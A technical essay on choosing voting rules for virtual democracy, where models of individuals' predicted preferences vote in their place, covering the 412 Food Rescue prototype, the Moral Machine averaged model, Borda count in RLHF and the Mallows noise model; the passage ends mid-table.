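# Choosing a voting rule for virtual democracy, where predicted preferences vote in people's place

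## How virtual democracy works and where the voting rule enters

Virtual democracy automates decisions by holding a vote among statistical models, each of which predicts one person's preferences. People can form a sensible opinion about almost anything, but voting takes time, and nobody will study and vote on a new question several times a day. Instead, people answer a batch of example questions once, and software fits a model to each person's answers. For each real decision, the software predicts how each person would rank the options and combines the predicted rankings into a result. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, call the models a proxy for "the flesh and blood voters", whom one would ideally consult every time.

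Like any election, the combining step needs a voting rule, a procedure that turns individual rankings into one collective ranking or a winner. The choice of rule carries an extra risk in virtual democracy because the rankings are predictions. Some are wrong, so the outcome may differ from the one real ballots would have produced.

Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed the approach in 2018 for the split-second dilemmas of self-driving cars. Their system, built on answers to the Moral Machine survey, merges the models of all voters into one in advance, after which the voting rule hardly matters. The rule does matter in other systems, which keep the individual models and hold a fresh vote on every case. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026), a paper on ranking rules, makes the same distinction and adds that decisions from fresh votes may be inconsistent with one another.

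Predicted votes are already used in practice, mostly to fill in votes that people haven't cast. On Polis and Remesh, two platforms for online deliberation among thousands of people, no participant can review every opinion that the others submit. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid et al., 2026) reports that such platforms increasingly rely on models to predict the missing votes. In its experiments, models that predicted individual votes about equally well differed substantially in how well they preserved the collective pattern of support.

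### The food-donation system, step by step

The most detailed example comes from 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. Its volunteers pick up surplus food from donors such as grocery stores and drive it to recipients such as food pantries and shelters. A dispatcher decides who gets each donation. Choosing a nearby pantry saves the volunteer a long drive, but one further away may serve poorer people or may have received nothing for weeks. The staff were unsure how to balance these considerations. A fifth of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations, partly because dispatchers tended to remember the places they had served recently.

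Starting in 2017, researchers worked with the nonprofit on an algorithm for this decision. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, describe how they built it with the people it would affect. Twenty-three participants supplied the votes. Kahng (2021), in *Computational Perspectives on Democracy*, lists three who worked for 412 Food Rescue, eight for recipient organisations and six for donors, plus six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one). Fifteen participants stayed through all the sessions, and four of the six from donors dropped out. The people who eat the food took no part, which Kahng lists among the study's limits.

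The first step was to collect preferences. A web application made up two recipients at random and asked which of them should get the donation. It described each by seven features:

- travel time from the donor
- number of clients
- poverty rate
- median income
- access to fresh food in the neighbourhood
- weeks since the last donation
- number of donations in the past three months

It also gave the type of food on offer. Participants answered 40 to 50 such questions in a one-hour session, and thirteen of them later answered another 50 to 100. Kahng and colleagues report a total of roughly 100 comparisons per voter.

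The second step was to learn one model per person. Lee and colleagues used the Thurstone-Mosteller model, a standard model of choice between two things. It assigns each option x an average utility for person i, here a weighted sum of the option's features:

u_i(x) = w_i · x

The vector w_i holds one weight per feature, and these weights are all that the software has to learn about the person. The utility a person perceives at the moment of choice varies around this average according to a normal distribution, which allows for somebody answering the same question differently on different days. If σ is the standard deviation of that variation, the chance that person i picks x over y is

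Φ( (u_i(x) − u_i(y)) / (σ√2) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two options of equal utility give a coin toss, and the chance approaches 1 as the gap widens. The software adjusts the weights until they fit the person's recorded answers as closely as possible.

To predict a voter's ranking for a new donation, the software computes the utility of every eligible recipient and sorts them from highest to lowest. In an invented example, a voter has only two weights, −3 on travel time and +2 on poverty, and both features are scaled from 0 to 1. Pantry A has travel time 0.2 and poverty 0.3, so its utility is −0.6 + 0.6 = 0. Pantry B, at 0.5 and 0.9, gets −1.5 + 1.8 = 0.3. Shelter C, at 0.1 and 0.1, gets −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1. The predicted ranking is B, A, C. If the voter dislikes driving more than the model estimates, and the true weight on travel time is −4.5, the utilities become −0.3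 for A, −0.45 for B and −0.25 for C. The true ranking is then C, A, B, the reverse of the prediction, which shows that an error in one weight can put many pairs in the wrong order at once.

The last step combines the rankings. Lee and colleagues used Borda count, which awards points by position, and weighted the voters by group. The participants chose the weights, and all but one thought that influence should depend on a person's role. On average they gave 46% of the voting power to 412 Food Rescue, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Even the donors put donors last or tied for last, since their involvement ends when the food leaves the building. Members of each group shared its votes equally. The final system had three staff models and six donor models, so each staff model had about 15% of the votes and each donor model less than 2%. A mistake in a staff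 model therefore counted about eight times as much as one in a donor model.

The output was a list of the twelve highest-ranked recipients, which took about five seconds to compute. A human dispatcher made the final choice, so the order of all twelve matters, not just which recipient ranks first.

### How accurate the models were

Kahng and colleagues measure accuracy by β (beta), the share of pairwise comparisons that a voter's model predicts correctly, and put it at about 0.9 for the food system. Lee and colleagues' own tests of fourteen learned models, on 50 new comparisons per person, gave a lower mean of about 0.83, with results from 0.56 to 0.94. At 0.56 a model gets 22 of the 50 comparisons wrong, which is hardly better than guessing. For the eight participants who left early, average accuracy in cross-validation (a test on answers held back from the fitting) was 0.819. The low 0.80s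 seem a fairer summary of these models' accuracy than 0.9, though any average hides the one or two voters whose models were close to useless.

Some of the error comes from the form of the model. A weighted sum can favour large or small recipients but not mid-sized ones, which Kahng reports several participants wanted to favour because a carload of food suits an organisation of that size. The researchers tried decision trees, neural networks and other more flexible models, but with so few answers per person, the linear ones predicted best.

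Participants also introduced error. Some said they had applied their principles inconsistently, especially in the first few questions, and Lee and colleagues noticed that these people's models tended to be less accurate. The researchers asked participants to write an explicit scoring rule themselves and then choose between it and the learned model. Ten of the fifteen chose the learned model. A shelter director chose his handmade rule, although it predicted only 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He trusted the rule more because he thought policy should follow from principles and not from case-by-case reactions. A staff member found that her handmade rule favoured poor neighbourhoods, while her answers to the paired questions leaned towards short drives.

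These cases make it harder to say whether a model has predicted a voter's "true" preference. The theory of virtual democracy assumes that each voter has one definite ranking of the options. It is debatable whether the shelter director's answers or principles should count as that ranking, and a model can predict one accurately while getting the other wrong.

### What the system achieved, and whether anyone uses it

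Lee and colleagues replayed 1,760 past donations from March to August 2018, with 380 eligible recipients, and compared the algorithm's choices with those the dispatchers had made. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which here runs from 0 (every organisation gets the same number of donations) to 100 (one gets everything). It fell from 68 under the dispatchers to 42 under the algorithm, while a random draw among the available recipients scored 32. The less-served half of the organisations received about 20% of donations instead of 5%. The median distance volunteers had to travel also fell, from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

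These results are good for the system as a whole, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from Borda count. The system was compared with human dispatchers and a lottery, but not with a second voting rule applied to the same predicted rankings. Nobody asked the participants to rank 380 recipients by hand either, so the collective result could not be checked against their real preferences.

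The replay used historical data. The authors named deployment in the field as their next step, and Kahng's thesis still described it that way in August 2021. The dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue now use a different tool, Suggested Nonprofits, which is part of Food Rescue Hero, the software platform that grew out of the nonprofit. The platform now has around 65,000 volunteer drivers and operates in about 30 cities, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *S3 Episode 9* (2026), a podcast with the platform's founder. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* credits a partnership with Min Kyung Lee, the first author of *WeBuildAI*, for identifying the factors that matter. But the method it describes is a filter followed by a fixed ranking. The software removes recipients that are closed or cannot take the food, then moves up those that are close to the donor or have waited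 a long time. The description includes no models of individual people and no vote.

This simpler method also seems to help with equity. Ridge, writing for the platform in *People Over Algorithms*, says that the quarter of sites with the fewest rescues have doubled their rescues since the tool was introduced. She insists that people on the ground should make the decisions and that software should only support them.

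412 Food Rescue has used other algorithms for other jobs. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* covers a system that decides which volunteers to notify about a rescue. *RescueLens* (Raman, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model has sorted volunteers' feedback there since May 2025. In Indiana, Alexandros Psomas, a co-author of *WeBuildAI*, helped build a platform for rejected truckloads of food. The platform went live in April 2024 and uses no voters. According to *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024), it finds the food bank nearest to the driver's starting point and the one nearest to the destination, and sends the load to whichever has so far received less per person served.

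The best-documented case of virtual democracy is a prototype. It provides realistic figures for the number of voters, the number of options and the accuracy of the models, but no record of how often its recommendations differed from what the stakeholders would have voted for.

### The basic voting rules

A ranking lists the options from best to worst, and a profile is the collection of all the voters' rankings. Virtual democracy involves two profiles. The true profile contains the rankings the voters actually hold, and the predicted profile contains the rankings the models produce for them. Virtual democracy applies the voting rule to the predicted profile.

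Plurality, the most familiar rule, counts only first places. Borda count uses each voter's whole ranking. With m options, it gives a voter's first choice m − 1 points, the second m − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last, then orders the options by total points. If the options are 380 food recipients, a first place gets 379 points and a second place 378, so a small error in one voter's ranking barely changes the totals.

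A different family of rules starts from head-to-head contests. One option beats another head to head if more than half of the voters rank it higher. When these majorities form an order without ties or cycles, a majority-based rule returns that order. (The technical name is "pairwise-majority consistent".) Several well-known rules belong to the family, and they part ways only when the majorities do not line up so neatly:

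- Copeland's method orders the options by the number of contests they win.
- The Kemeny rule looks for the ranking that disagrees with the voters on the fewest pairs, summed over all voters.
- The Slater rule looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest majority results.
- Ranked pairs accepts the majorities from the largest to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle.
- Schulze's method compares options through chains of majorities, and judges each chain by its weakest link.

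Borda count can give a different result from all of these with only five voters and three options. Suppose three voters rank a, b, c and the other two rank b, c, a.

| Option | First places | Borda points | Head-to-head results |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3×2 + 2×0 = 6 | beats b 3–2, beats c 3–2 |
| b | 2 | 3×1 + 2×2 = 7 | loses to a 2–3, beats c 5–0 |
| c | 0 | 3×0 + 2×1 = 2 | loses to both |

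Every majority-based rule returns the ranking a, b, c. Plurality also elects a. Borda count puts b first, because nobody ranks b below second place while two of the five voters put a last. People have long disagreed about whether a narrow majority should prevail over a broadly acceptable compromise, and we cannot resolve that disagreement by calculation.

How often such conflicts arise depends on the electorate. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a study in which models of individual people vote on an AI system's answers, juries drawn from a single historical period chose the same answer under four rules in 7 of 9 cases. The rules were plurality, Borda count, Copeland's method and instant-runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the weakest option. The results for juries that mixed periods suggest that the rule matters more when the voters are more diverse. A food charity's stakeholders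 have different roles, so they may well be diverse in this way.

### Why no rule is perfect

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that even a short list of demands can rule out every voting rule except dictatorships, which copy the ranking of one fixed voter. Listing what a good rule should do may therefore not lead to an acceptable one. His theorem assumes that there are at least three options and that the rule must return a ranking for every possible profile of voters' rankings. The first demand is that if all voters prefer x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y. The second is that the collective order of x and y depends only on how the voters order those two, whatever they think of z.

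Borda count fails the second demand. If the two voters who rank b, c, a move c to last place, their ranking becomes b, a, c. All five voters still order a and b as before, but a now has 3×2 + 2×1 = 8 points against 7 for b. Moving c has therefore flipped the collective order of a and b.

Majority-based rules have a different problem because majorities can form a cycle. Suppose three voters rank the options a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two votes to one. To produce a ranking, a rule has to override one of these majorities, and that choice must depend on more than the votes between those two options.

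Kahng and colleagues conclude from such results that the best rule depends on the context. In virtual democracy, some of the ballots are wrong, and they propose to use this as a criterion for choosing the rule.

### Robustness to prediction errors

In the earlier example, three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a. Suppose this is the true profile, but the model of one of the three voters wrongly predicts b, a, c. In the predicted profile b beats a by three votes to two, so every majority-based rule now puts b first instead of a. Borda count gives b 8 points and a 5, so its order doesn't change. Now suppose instead that the model of one of the other two voters wrongly predicts b, a, c. The majority order stays the same, but a and b tie at 7 points under Borda count.

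Each rule thus withstands one of these errors but not the other. Which rule is more robust depends on which errors the models are likely to make, how many voters there are, and how far apart the options are in the true profile. A rule is robust to prediction errors if its result on the predicted profile is likely to match its result on the true profile. The results compared may be whole rankings, winners, or the order of two particular options.

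The definition compares each rule with itself. Borda count is robust if it produces the same order from predicted preferences as from true ones, whether or not one thinks that order is the right one. A rule that ignored the voters and always listed the recipients alphabetically would be perfectly robust. Robustness can therefore help choose among rules that are already reasonable, and Kahng and colleagues ask which of those rules are likely to be robust.

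## Why the rule hardly matters when all voters are merged into one model

The self-driving-car system mentioned earlier almost entirely avoids the choice of a voting rule. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built it from answers on Moral Machine, a website about cars with failed brakes. In each question, the visitor chooses which of two groups of characters the car should sacrifice to spare the other. The researchers had 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each.

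The software describes every outcome by 23 features. They cover whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 character types (such as pregnant women, male athletes or dogs), and how many there are in total. As in the food-donation system, the software fits a Thurstone-Mosteller model to each voter's answers, with one weight per feature. But a car about to crash has a split second to decide, and it can't consult 1.3 million models. The researchers therefore replaced them in advance with one summary model, whose weights are the plain average of all N voters' weights:

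w̄ = (w_1 + … + w_N) / N

In an emergency, the car computes the utility w̄ · x of each possible outcome x and chooses the outcome with the highest utility. The paper's main theorem shows that if we treat the summary model as a description of an electorate, this outcome also wins under nearly every voting rule.

### Reading a model as an electorate

The theorem is about permutation processes, which give a probability to every possible ranking of any finite set of options, even when there are infinitely many possible options, as with traffic dilemmas. A process is consistent if dropping an option doesn't change the probability of any ranking of the others. Any consistent process can be described as drawing a random utility for each option, then sorting the options from highest to lowest utility.

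The two standard processes give each option x a typical utility μ_x and add independent noise with the same spread to each. The noise follows a normal distribution in the Thurstone-Mosteller process and a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer right tail, in the Plackett-Luce process. Plackett-Luce is easier to calculate by hand because it amounts to filling the ranking from the top, picking each remaining option with probability proportional to its fixed strength.

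Noothigattu and colleagues treat these probabilities as shares of voters. Suppose options a, b and c have strengths 3, 2 and 1 in a Plackett-Luce process. The ranking a, b, c has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3, so 20 voters in an imaginary electorate of 60 hold it. The table pairs each ranking that places a above b with the same ranking after a and b are swapped.

| a above b | Voters | a and b exchanged | Voters |
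|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 20 | b, a, c | 15 |
| a, c, b | 10 | b, c, a | 5 |
| c, a, b | 6 | c, b, a | 4 |

In every row, the ranking on the left has more voters, so option a swap-dominates option b. This means that every ranking that places a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. Here b also swap-dominates c, and the voting rules all agree. Option a has 30 first places against 20 for b and 10 for c. It gets 81 Borda points against 64 for b and 35 for c, and it beats b by 36 to 24 and c by 45 to 15.

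### Why the rules agree on the winner

The first half of the proof shows that higher typical utility leads to swap-dominance. Suppose μ_a is greater than μ_b, and take any two utility values, a high one u and a low one v. Either a drew u and b drew v, or the other way round. With normal noise, after the equal terms cancel, which of these is more likely depends only on the sign of

(u − v)(μ_a − μ_b)

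Both factors are positive, so a is more likely to have drawn the higher value. The noise is independent, so the utilities of the other options don't affect this comparison. Every combination of utilities that puts a above b is therefore more likely than the same combination with a's and b's values exchanged. Adding up the likelihoods of all the combinations that produce a given ranking shows that a swap-dominates b. A similar calculation works for Gumbel noise.

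The second half requires the voting rule to be anonymous, neutral and monotonic. An anonymous rule ignores who cast which ballot. A neutral rule treats all options alike, so swapping the names of two options on every ballot swaps them in the result. Under a monotonic rule, moving a winning option up on some ballots can't make it lose or make a losing option win.

Suppose a rule with these properties chose b but not a in the electorate of 60. Now suppose the surplus voters in each row of the table swap a and b in their rankings: five who hold a, b, c; five who hold a, c, b; and two who hold c, a, b. This only raises b and lowers a, so by monotonicity a still loses. But the new electorate is the old one with the names a and b exchanged. For example, 20 voters now hold b, a, c and 15 hold a, b, c. Since b won before, neutrality requires a to win now, a contradiction.

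So if the rule accepts b as a winner, it must also accept a. Because it must accept at least one option, it accepts the one that swap-dominates all the others, though possibly in a tie. Plurality, Borda count and Copeland's method all have the three properties. Swap-dominance also fixes the order of the remaining options under Borda count and in head-to-head contests, so these methods agree on the whole ranking.

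This saves a lot of computing. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and under Thurstone-Mosteller it can be hard to compute the probability of even one. The car only needs to compute ten utilities. With this kind of summary model, Borda count and Copeland's method also make consistent choices when some options drop out, which they don't do for every electorate.

Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extended the argument to two weaker kinds of dominance. Option a majority-dominates b if at least as many voters prefer a to b as prefer b to a. It position-dominates b if, for every k, at least as many voters rank a among their top k options as rank b there. Swap-dominance implies both. When majority dominance gives an order without cycles, the Kemeny rule and seven others choose its top option. When position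 dominance gives a complete order, Borda count chooses its top option, as does any other rule that awards strictly fewer points for each lower place. The two orders coincide if the utilities are drawn independently from distributions that belong to one of several common families, such as the normal, Poisson or gamma, and differ in only one parameter.

Voting rules don't always choose the same option. The paper repeats an example with 11 voters: four rank a, b, c; two rank b, a, c; three rank b, c, a; and two rank c, a, b. Majority-based rules choose a, because it beats each of the others by 6 to 5. But five voters rank b first, against four for a, and nine place b in their top two, against eight for a, so Borda count chooses b by 14 points to 12. No Thurstone-Mosteller or Plackett-Luce model can produce this electorate.

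### How accurate the merged model is

The theorem is about the summary model, so it is useful only if that model represents the voters well. Noothigattu and colleagues tested learning and merging separately on artificial voters whose true weights they knew. In both tests, they counted how often the system chose the same winner as Borda count applied to the voters' true models. The standard setting had 10 features and 5 options, with 20 voters in the learning test. Each of the other rows changes one number.

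| Setting | Learning, 30 answers per voter | Learning, 100 answers per voter | Merging, with many voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.3% | 92.4% | 93.9% |
| 40 voters | 89.3% | 94.9% | n/a |
| 3 options | 88.8% | 93.5% | 96.2% |
| 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% | 94.7% |

The Moral Machine data could be used to test only the merging step, because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would have chosen collectively. The test estimated the Borda winner by drawing voters at random and sampling a ranking from each one's model. Across 3,000 test cases, the summary model chose the same winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

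These are good results for merging, but they don't show whether the individual models were right. A typical voter gave about 14 answers, which is too few to determine 23 weights. In the artificial test with 20 features, even 30 answers per voter led to the right winner only three times in four. The paper acknowledges that 14 may be too few and points to later work by Kim and colleagues that improved the predictions by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution.

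The tests also didn't include opposed camps of voters, where merging is most likely to go wrong, because the artificial voters' weights were all scattered around a common centre. The researchers compared the summary model only with Borda count, so we don't know how often it would have matched Copeland's method or plurality applied to the same voters.

### What merging does to opposed groups

Fioravanti and colleagues argue that when several notions of dominance favour the same option, their agreement helps to justify choosing it. But the agreement comes from the form of the summary model, which gives each option one typical utility plus independent noise. Such a model always describes an electorate that leans one way, with random dissent around it, so the rules would agree just as completely if the real voters were bitterly divided.

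Suppose half the voters rank three options x, m, y and the other half rank them y, m, x. In the first group's models, x has utility 3, m has 0.1 and y has −3, while the second group's models have the values for x and y reversed. The average utility is 0.1 for m and 0 for both x and y. Under the summary model, m wins by every rule, including plurality, since slightly more than a third of the imaginary electorate ranks it first, although no real voter does. Plurality applied to the real voters' rankings gives a tie between x and y. The compromise may well be a sensible choice, but plurality would not have selected it from the actual votes.

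Merging can also settle a dispute between a majority and a compromise without anyone noticing. Take the earlier electorate in which three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a, and give them these utilities:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three voters | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Each of the two voters | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Every rule applied to the summary model chooses b. If the three voters' utility for a were 3 instead of 2, a's average would rise to 1.8 and every rule would choose a, even though no voter's ranking would change. On the individual rankings, majority-based rules would still choose a and Borda count would still choose b.

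So the outcome depends on the sizes of the learned utilities, and it isn't obvious that these should decide a vote. A Thurstone-Mosteller model with fixed noise assigns large utilities to people who answer consistently, so averaging gives them more influence whether or not they care more than others. When a person has given fewer answers than the model has weights, the software can often find weights that fit all of the answers, and the fit then keeps improving as the weights grow. The size of the weights may then depend more on when the software stops fitting than on anything about the voter.

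### Borda count inside pooled training

Many systems merge people even earlier, by pooling everyone's answers and training one model on them. Chatbot developers do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a model learns from the comparisons to score responses, and the chatbot learns to produce responses with high scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the scoring model implicitly applies Borda count to the preferences of the people who made the comparisons.

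The usual scoring model is Bradley-Terry, the two-option case of Plackett-Luce. If the options have scores u(a) and u(b), it predicts that a beats b with probability σ(u(a) − u(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Let p(a, c) be the share of people who actually prefer a to c. When the model fits the data as well as possible, every option a satisfies

Σ_c σ(u(a) − u(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c)

where c runs over the other options. The right-hand side is the average number of options that people rank below a, which is a's Borda points per voter. The left-hand side grows with a's score. Options with more Borda points must therefore have higher scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and list several later rediscoveries.

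The result assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each option any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate it with an electorate in which 60% prefer a to both b and c, the other 40% rank a last, and 90% prefer b to c. Option a gets 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 Borda points per voter and b gets 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, so the pooled model ranks b first even though most voters prefer a.

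In the same example, a is worth 10 to its supporters and nothing to the rest, while b is worth at most 3 to anyone. The average utilities are 6 for a and 2.8 for b. If individual models recovered these utilities, averaging them as in the Moral Machine system would put a first. Pooled training and averaging individual models therefore choose different winners for the same voters, although neither involves an explicit vote. Pooled training ranks options by average utility if people's disagreements follow the same random pattern for every option, but in general no method can recover average utilities from pooled comparisons alone.

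Real scoring models can't give every option an independent score, which limits the Borda result. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that linear models can contradict a consistent majority order even when every pair gets the same number of comparisons. Halpern and colleagues explain that a linear model trained on pooled answers can even score one option below another when every person prefers the first. Averaging individual weights avoids this failure, because if every voter's weights favour x over y, so does their average. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes adding explicit constraints to pooled training so that the learned scores respect unanimous and majority preferences.

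Two papers also defend the standard method. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out that usually at most one person judges each pair of responses. They prove that a model trained on such data gives its highest score to the response that beats all others, if there is one. I think this defence is weaker than it sounds, because with one judge per pair the "majority" is one person's opinion. Where several people judge each pair, Xiao, Shi and colleagues propose taking a majority vote on it before training, which makes the model follow Copeland's method instead of Borda count. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* judges RLHF by average usefulness to users instead, and finds that the result is close to the best possible when the training data come from the same distribution as the model's own outputs.

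So developers who pool their data still choose a voting rule, in effect, when they decide how to process the comparisons.

### Why the choice returns with individual predictions

Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a mixture of several models might represent the voters more accurately than a single one, but they note that their theorem would no longer apply. In the electorate of five, for example, neither a nor b swap-dominates the other, so the rules can disagree. For a to swap-dominate b, the ranking a, c, b would have to be at least as common as b, c, a, but two voters hold b, c, a and nobody holds a, c, b. For b to swap-dominate a, the ranking b, a, c would have to be at least as common as a, b, c, but three voters hold a, b, c and nobody holds b, a, c.

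The food-donation system had so few voters that it did not need a summary model. It kept their rankings separate, so the voting rule had to resolve their disagreements. Errors in each voter's model also affected the vote directly, by misplacing options in that voter's ranking.

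## From prediction accuracy to a model of wrong rankings

Testing a voter's model yields β, the share of pairwise comparisons it predicts correctly, but very different errors can produce the same β. Ten options, for example, form 45 pairs. A predicted ranking with seven pairs in the wrong order may have moved the voter's favourite from first to eighth and kept the other options in order, or it may have mixed up neighbouring options throughout the list. To compare voting rules, Kahng and colleagues therefore need a probability for every wrong ranking as well as an error rate. They take these probabilities from the 1957 Mallows model. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026), a paper on software that predicts rankings, still describes it as the most prominent model based on distances between rankings.

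### One correct ranking, or one for each voter

Much of the theory of noisy votes assumes that all the voters are trying to identify a single correct answer. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) starts with two options, x and y, one of which is truly better. Each voter independently picks the better option with the same probability p, which is greater than 1/2. Suppose p is 2/3 and two of three voters pick x. These votes have probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27 if x is better, but only 2/27 if y is better, so the majority winner is more likely to be the correct answer. A voting rule that always returns the answer under which the observed votes are most probable is called a maximum-likelihood estimator.

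The Marquis de Condorcet extended this idea to longer rankings in the 18th century. He assumed that a voter orders each pair of options correctly with probability p, and he worked out the answer for up to three options. In *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, Young (1988) completed the solution, which is the Kemeny rule. Each pair on which a voter disagrees with the supposed truth multiplies the probability of the votes by φ (phi) = (1 − p)/p. Because φ is less than 1, the most likely truth is the ranking with the fewest disagreements, which is the one the Kemeny rule selects.

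The most likely ranking doesn't always start with the option most likely to be best. This can happen in the electorate where three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a, if all five are trying to identify one correct ranking. The ranking a, b, c disagrees with the voters on 4 pairs in total, compared with 5 for b, a, c and 6 for b, c, a, so a, b, c is the most likely to be correct at any noise level. But two fairly likely rankings put b first, while the only other ranking that puts a first has 9 disagreements. If all six rankings are equally likely before the vote, a is best with probability 57% when φ is 0.5, against 42% for b. With more noise, when φ is 0.9, b leads by 40% to 37%. Young found that with enough noise, the Borda winner is always the option most likely to be best. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (Procaccia, Reddi and Shah, 2012) extended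 the result to choosing several options at once.

A different kind of noise makes Borda count the best estimator at any noise level. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) suppose that a ballot's probability doubles with each place higher it ranks the correct winner. The probability of all the votes is then proportional to 2 raised to the power of the winner's Borda points. In the electorate of five, b has 7 points and a has 6, so b is twice as likely as a to be the correct winner.

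Conitzer and Sandholm assume that voters' errors are independent and follow the same distribution. Under these conditions, if the same truth best explains the votes of each of two groups, it also best explains their combined votes. Some voting rules give two groups the same result but give a different one when their votes are combined, so they can't be the best estimator under any noise model of this kind. If errors may depend on one another, however, every rule is the best estimator under some noise model, so whether a rule is the best estimator depends on what we assume about the noise.

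Virtual democracy starts from another view of voting, which Conitzer and Sandholm describe but set aside. On this view, people want different things and vote to reach a compromise. A volunteer who prefers short drives and a pantry director who puts poor neighbourhoods first each have their own true ranking, and the noise comes from the software's predictions of those rankings. The Kemeny rule is the best way to find a single hidden ranking under Mallows noise, but virtual democracy has no such ranking, so that result doesn't make the rule robust to prediction errors.

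### The Mallows model

The model measures errors by the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs that two rankings order differently. The rankings a, b, c and c, a, b are at distance 2, because they disagree about a and c and about b and c. If d is the distance between a voter's true ranking and some other ranking, the probability that the software predicts the other ranking is

φ^d / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For m options it equals

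Z = (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²) … (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1))

The parameter φ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the amount of noise. Near 0 the prediction is almost always right, and at 1 all rankings are equally likely. With three options and φ = 0.5, Z is 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625. A voter whose true ranking is a, b, c then gets these predictions:

| Predicted ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | φ^d | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
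| a, b, c | 0 | 1 | 38.1% |
| a, c, b | 1 | 0.5 | 19.0% |
| b, a, c | 1 | 0.5 | 19.0% |
| b, c, a | 2 | 0.25 | 9.5% |
| c, a, b | 2 | 0.25 | 9.5% |
| c, b, a | 3 | 0.125 | 4.8% |

The software predicts the correct ranking more often than any other, but it still gets the ranking wrong more than 60% of the time. It puts a and b in the correct order in 66.7% of predictions, b and c also in 66.7%, and a and c in 76.2%.

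Tossing a biased coin for each pair can generate the same probabilities. The coin gives the true order with probability 1/(1 + φ), which is 2/3 here. If the results form a cycle, they are all discarded and every pair is tossed again, until the results form a ranking. Of the two possible cycles, the one in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a has probability 4/27, and its opposite has 2/27. Discarding cycles therefore removes more wrong results than right ones for the pair a and c, which is why the model orders distant options more accurately than neighbours.

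### Turning β into φ

If the only comparisons tested were between neighbours in the voter's true ranking, β would equal 1/(1 + φ), and a β of 0.9 would give φ = 0.11. Kahng and colleagues consider this too optimistic. With so little noise, options three places apart would keep their order 99.6% of the time, and options 30 places apart practically always. They assume instead that the test compares the voter's first choice with the option in place κ (kappa). Then

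β = κ/(1 − φ^κ) − (κ − 1)/(1 − φ^(κ−1))

The proof builds the predicted ranking by inserting the options one at a time, in their true order. Each new option is most likely to go at the bottom, and each higher position is φ times as likely as the one below it. With φ = 0.5, option b goes below a with probability 2/3 and above it with probability 1/3. Option c then goes last with probability 4/7, in the middle with 2/7 and first with 1/7. It ends up above a if it goes first, or if it goes in the middle when b is already above a. The probability of this is 1/7 + 2/7 × 1/3 = 5/21, so a stays above c with probability 16/21, or 76.2%. Inserting more options later can't change the order of a and c. Adding up the same kinds of cases for an option in place κ gives the general formula.

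No simple formula gives φ in terms of β and κ, but a computer can easily find the value numerically. For their proofs, Kahng and colleagues use an upper bound:

φ ≤ ((1 − β)/β)^(1/(2κ−1))

The table applies both to β = 0.9. The last two columns, calculated from the exact φ, show how the noise affects a long ranking.

| κ | φ | Upper bound on φ | Neighbours keep their order | True favourite stays first |
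|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 90% | 89% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 58% | 29% |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 54% | 15% |

So the same measured accuracy can mean that the software usually identifies a voter's favourite or usually misses it, depending on κ, which nobody measures. Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that comparing exactly these two places is unrealistic. They hope that some value of κ connects β to φ correctly, and they try to prove results that hold for any κ.

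The formula also applies lower down the ranking, because under the Mallows model only the distance between two options matters. If p_k is the probability that two options k places apart keep their order, then

p_k = (k + 1)/(1 − φ^(k+1)) − k/(1 − φ^k)

Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, give an equivalent formula and trace the result to Mallows himself. For φ = 0.5:

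| Places apart (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
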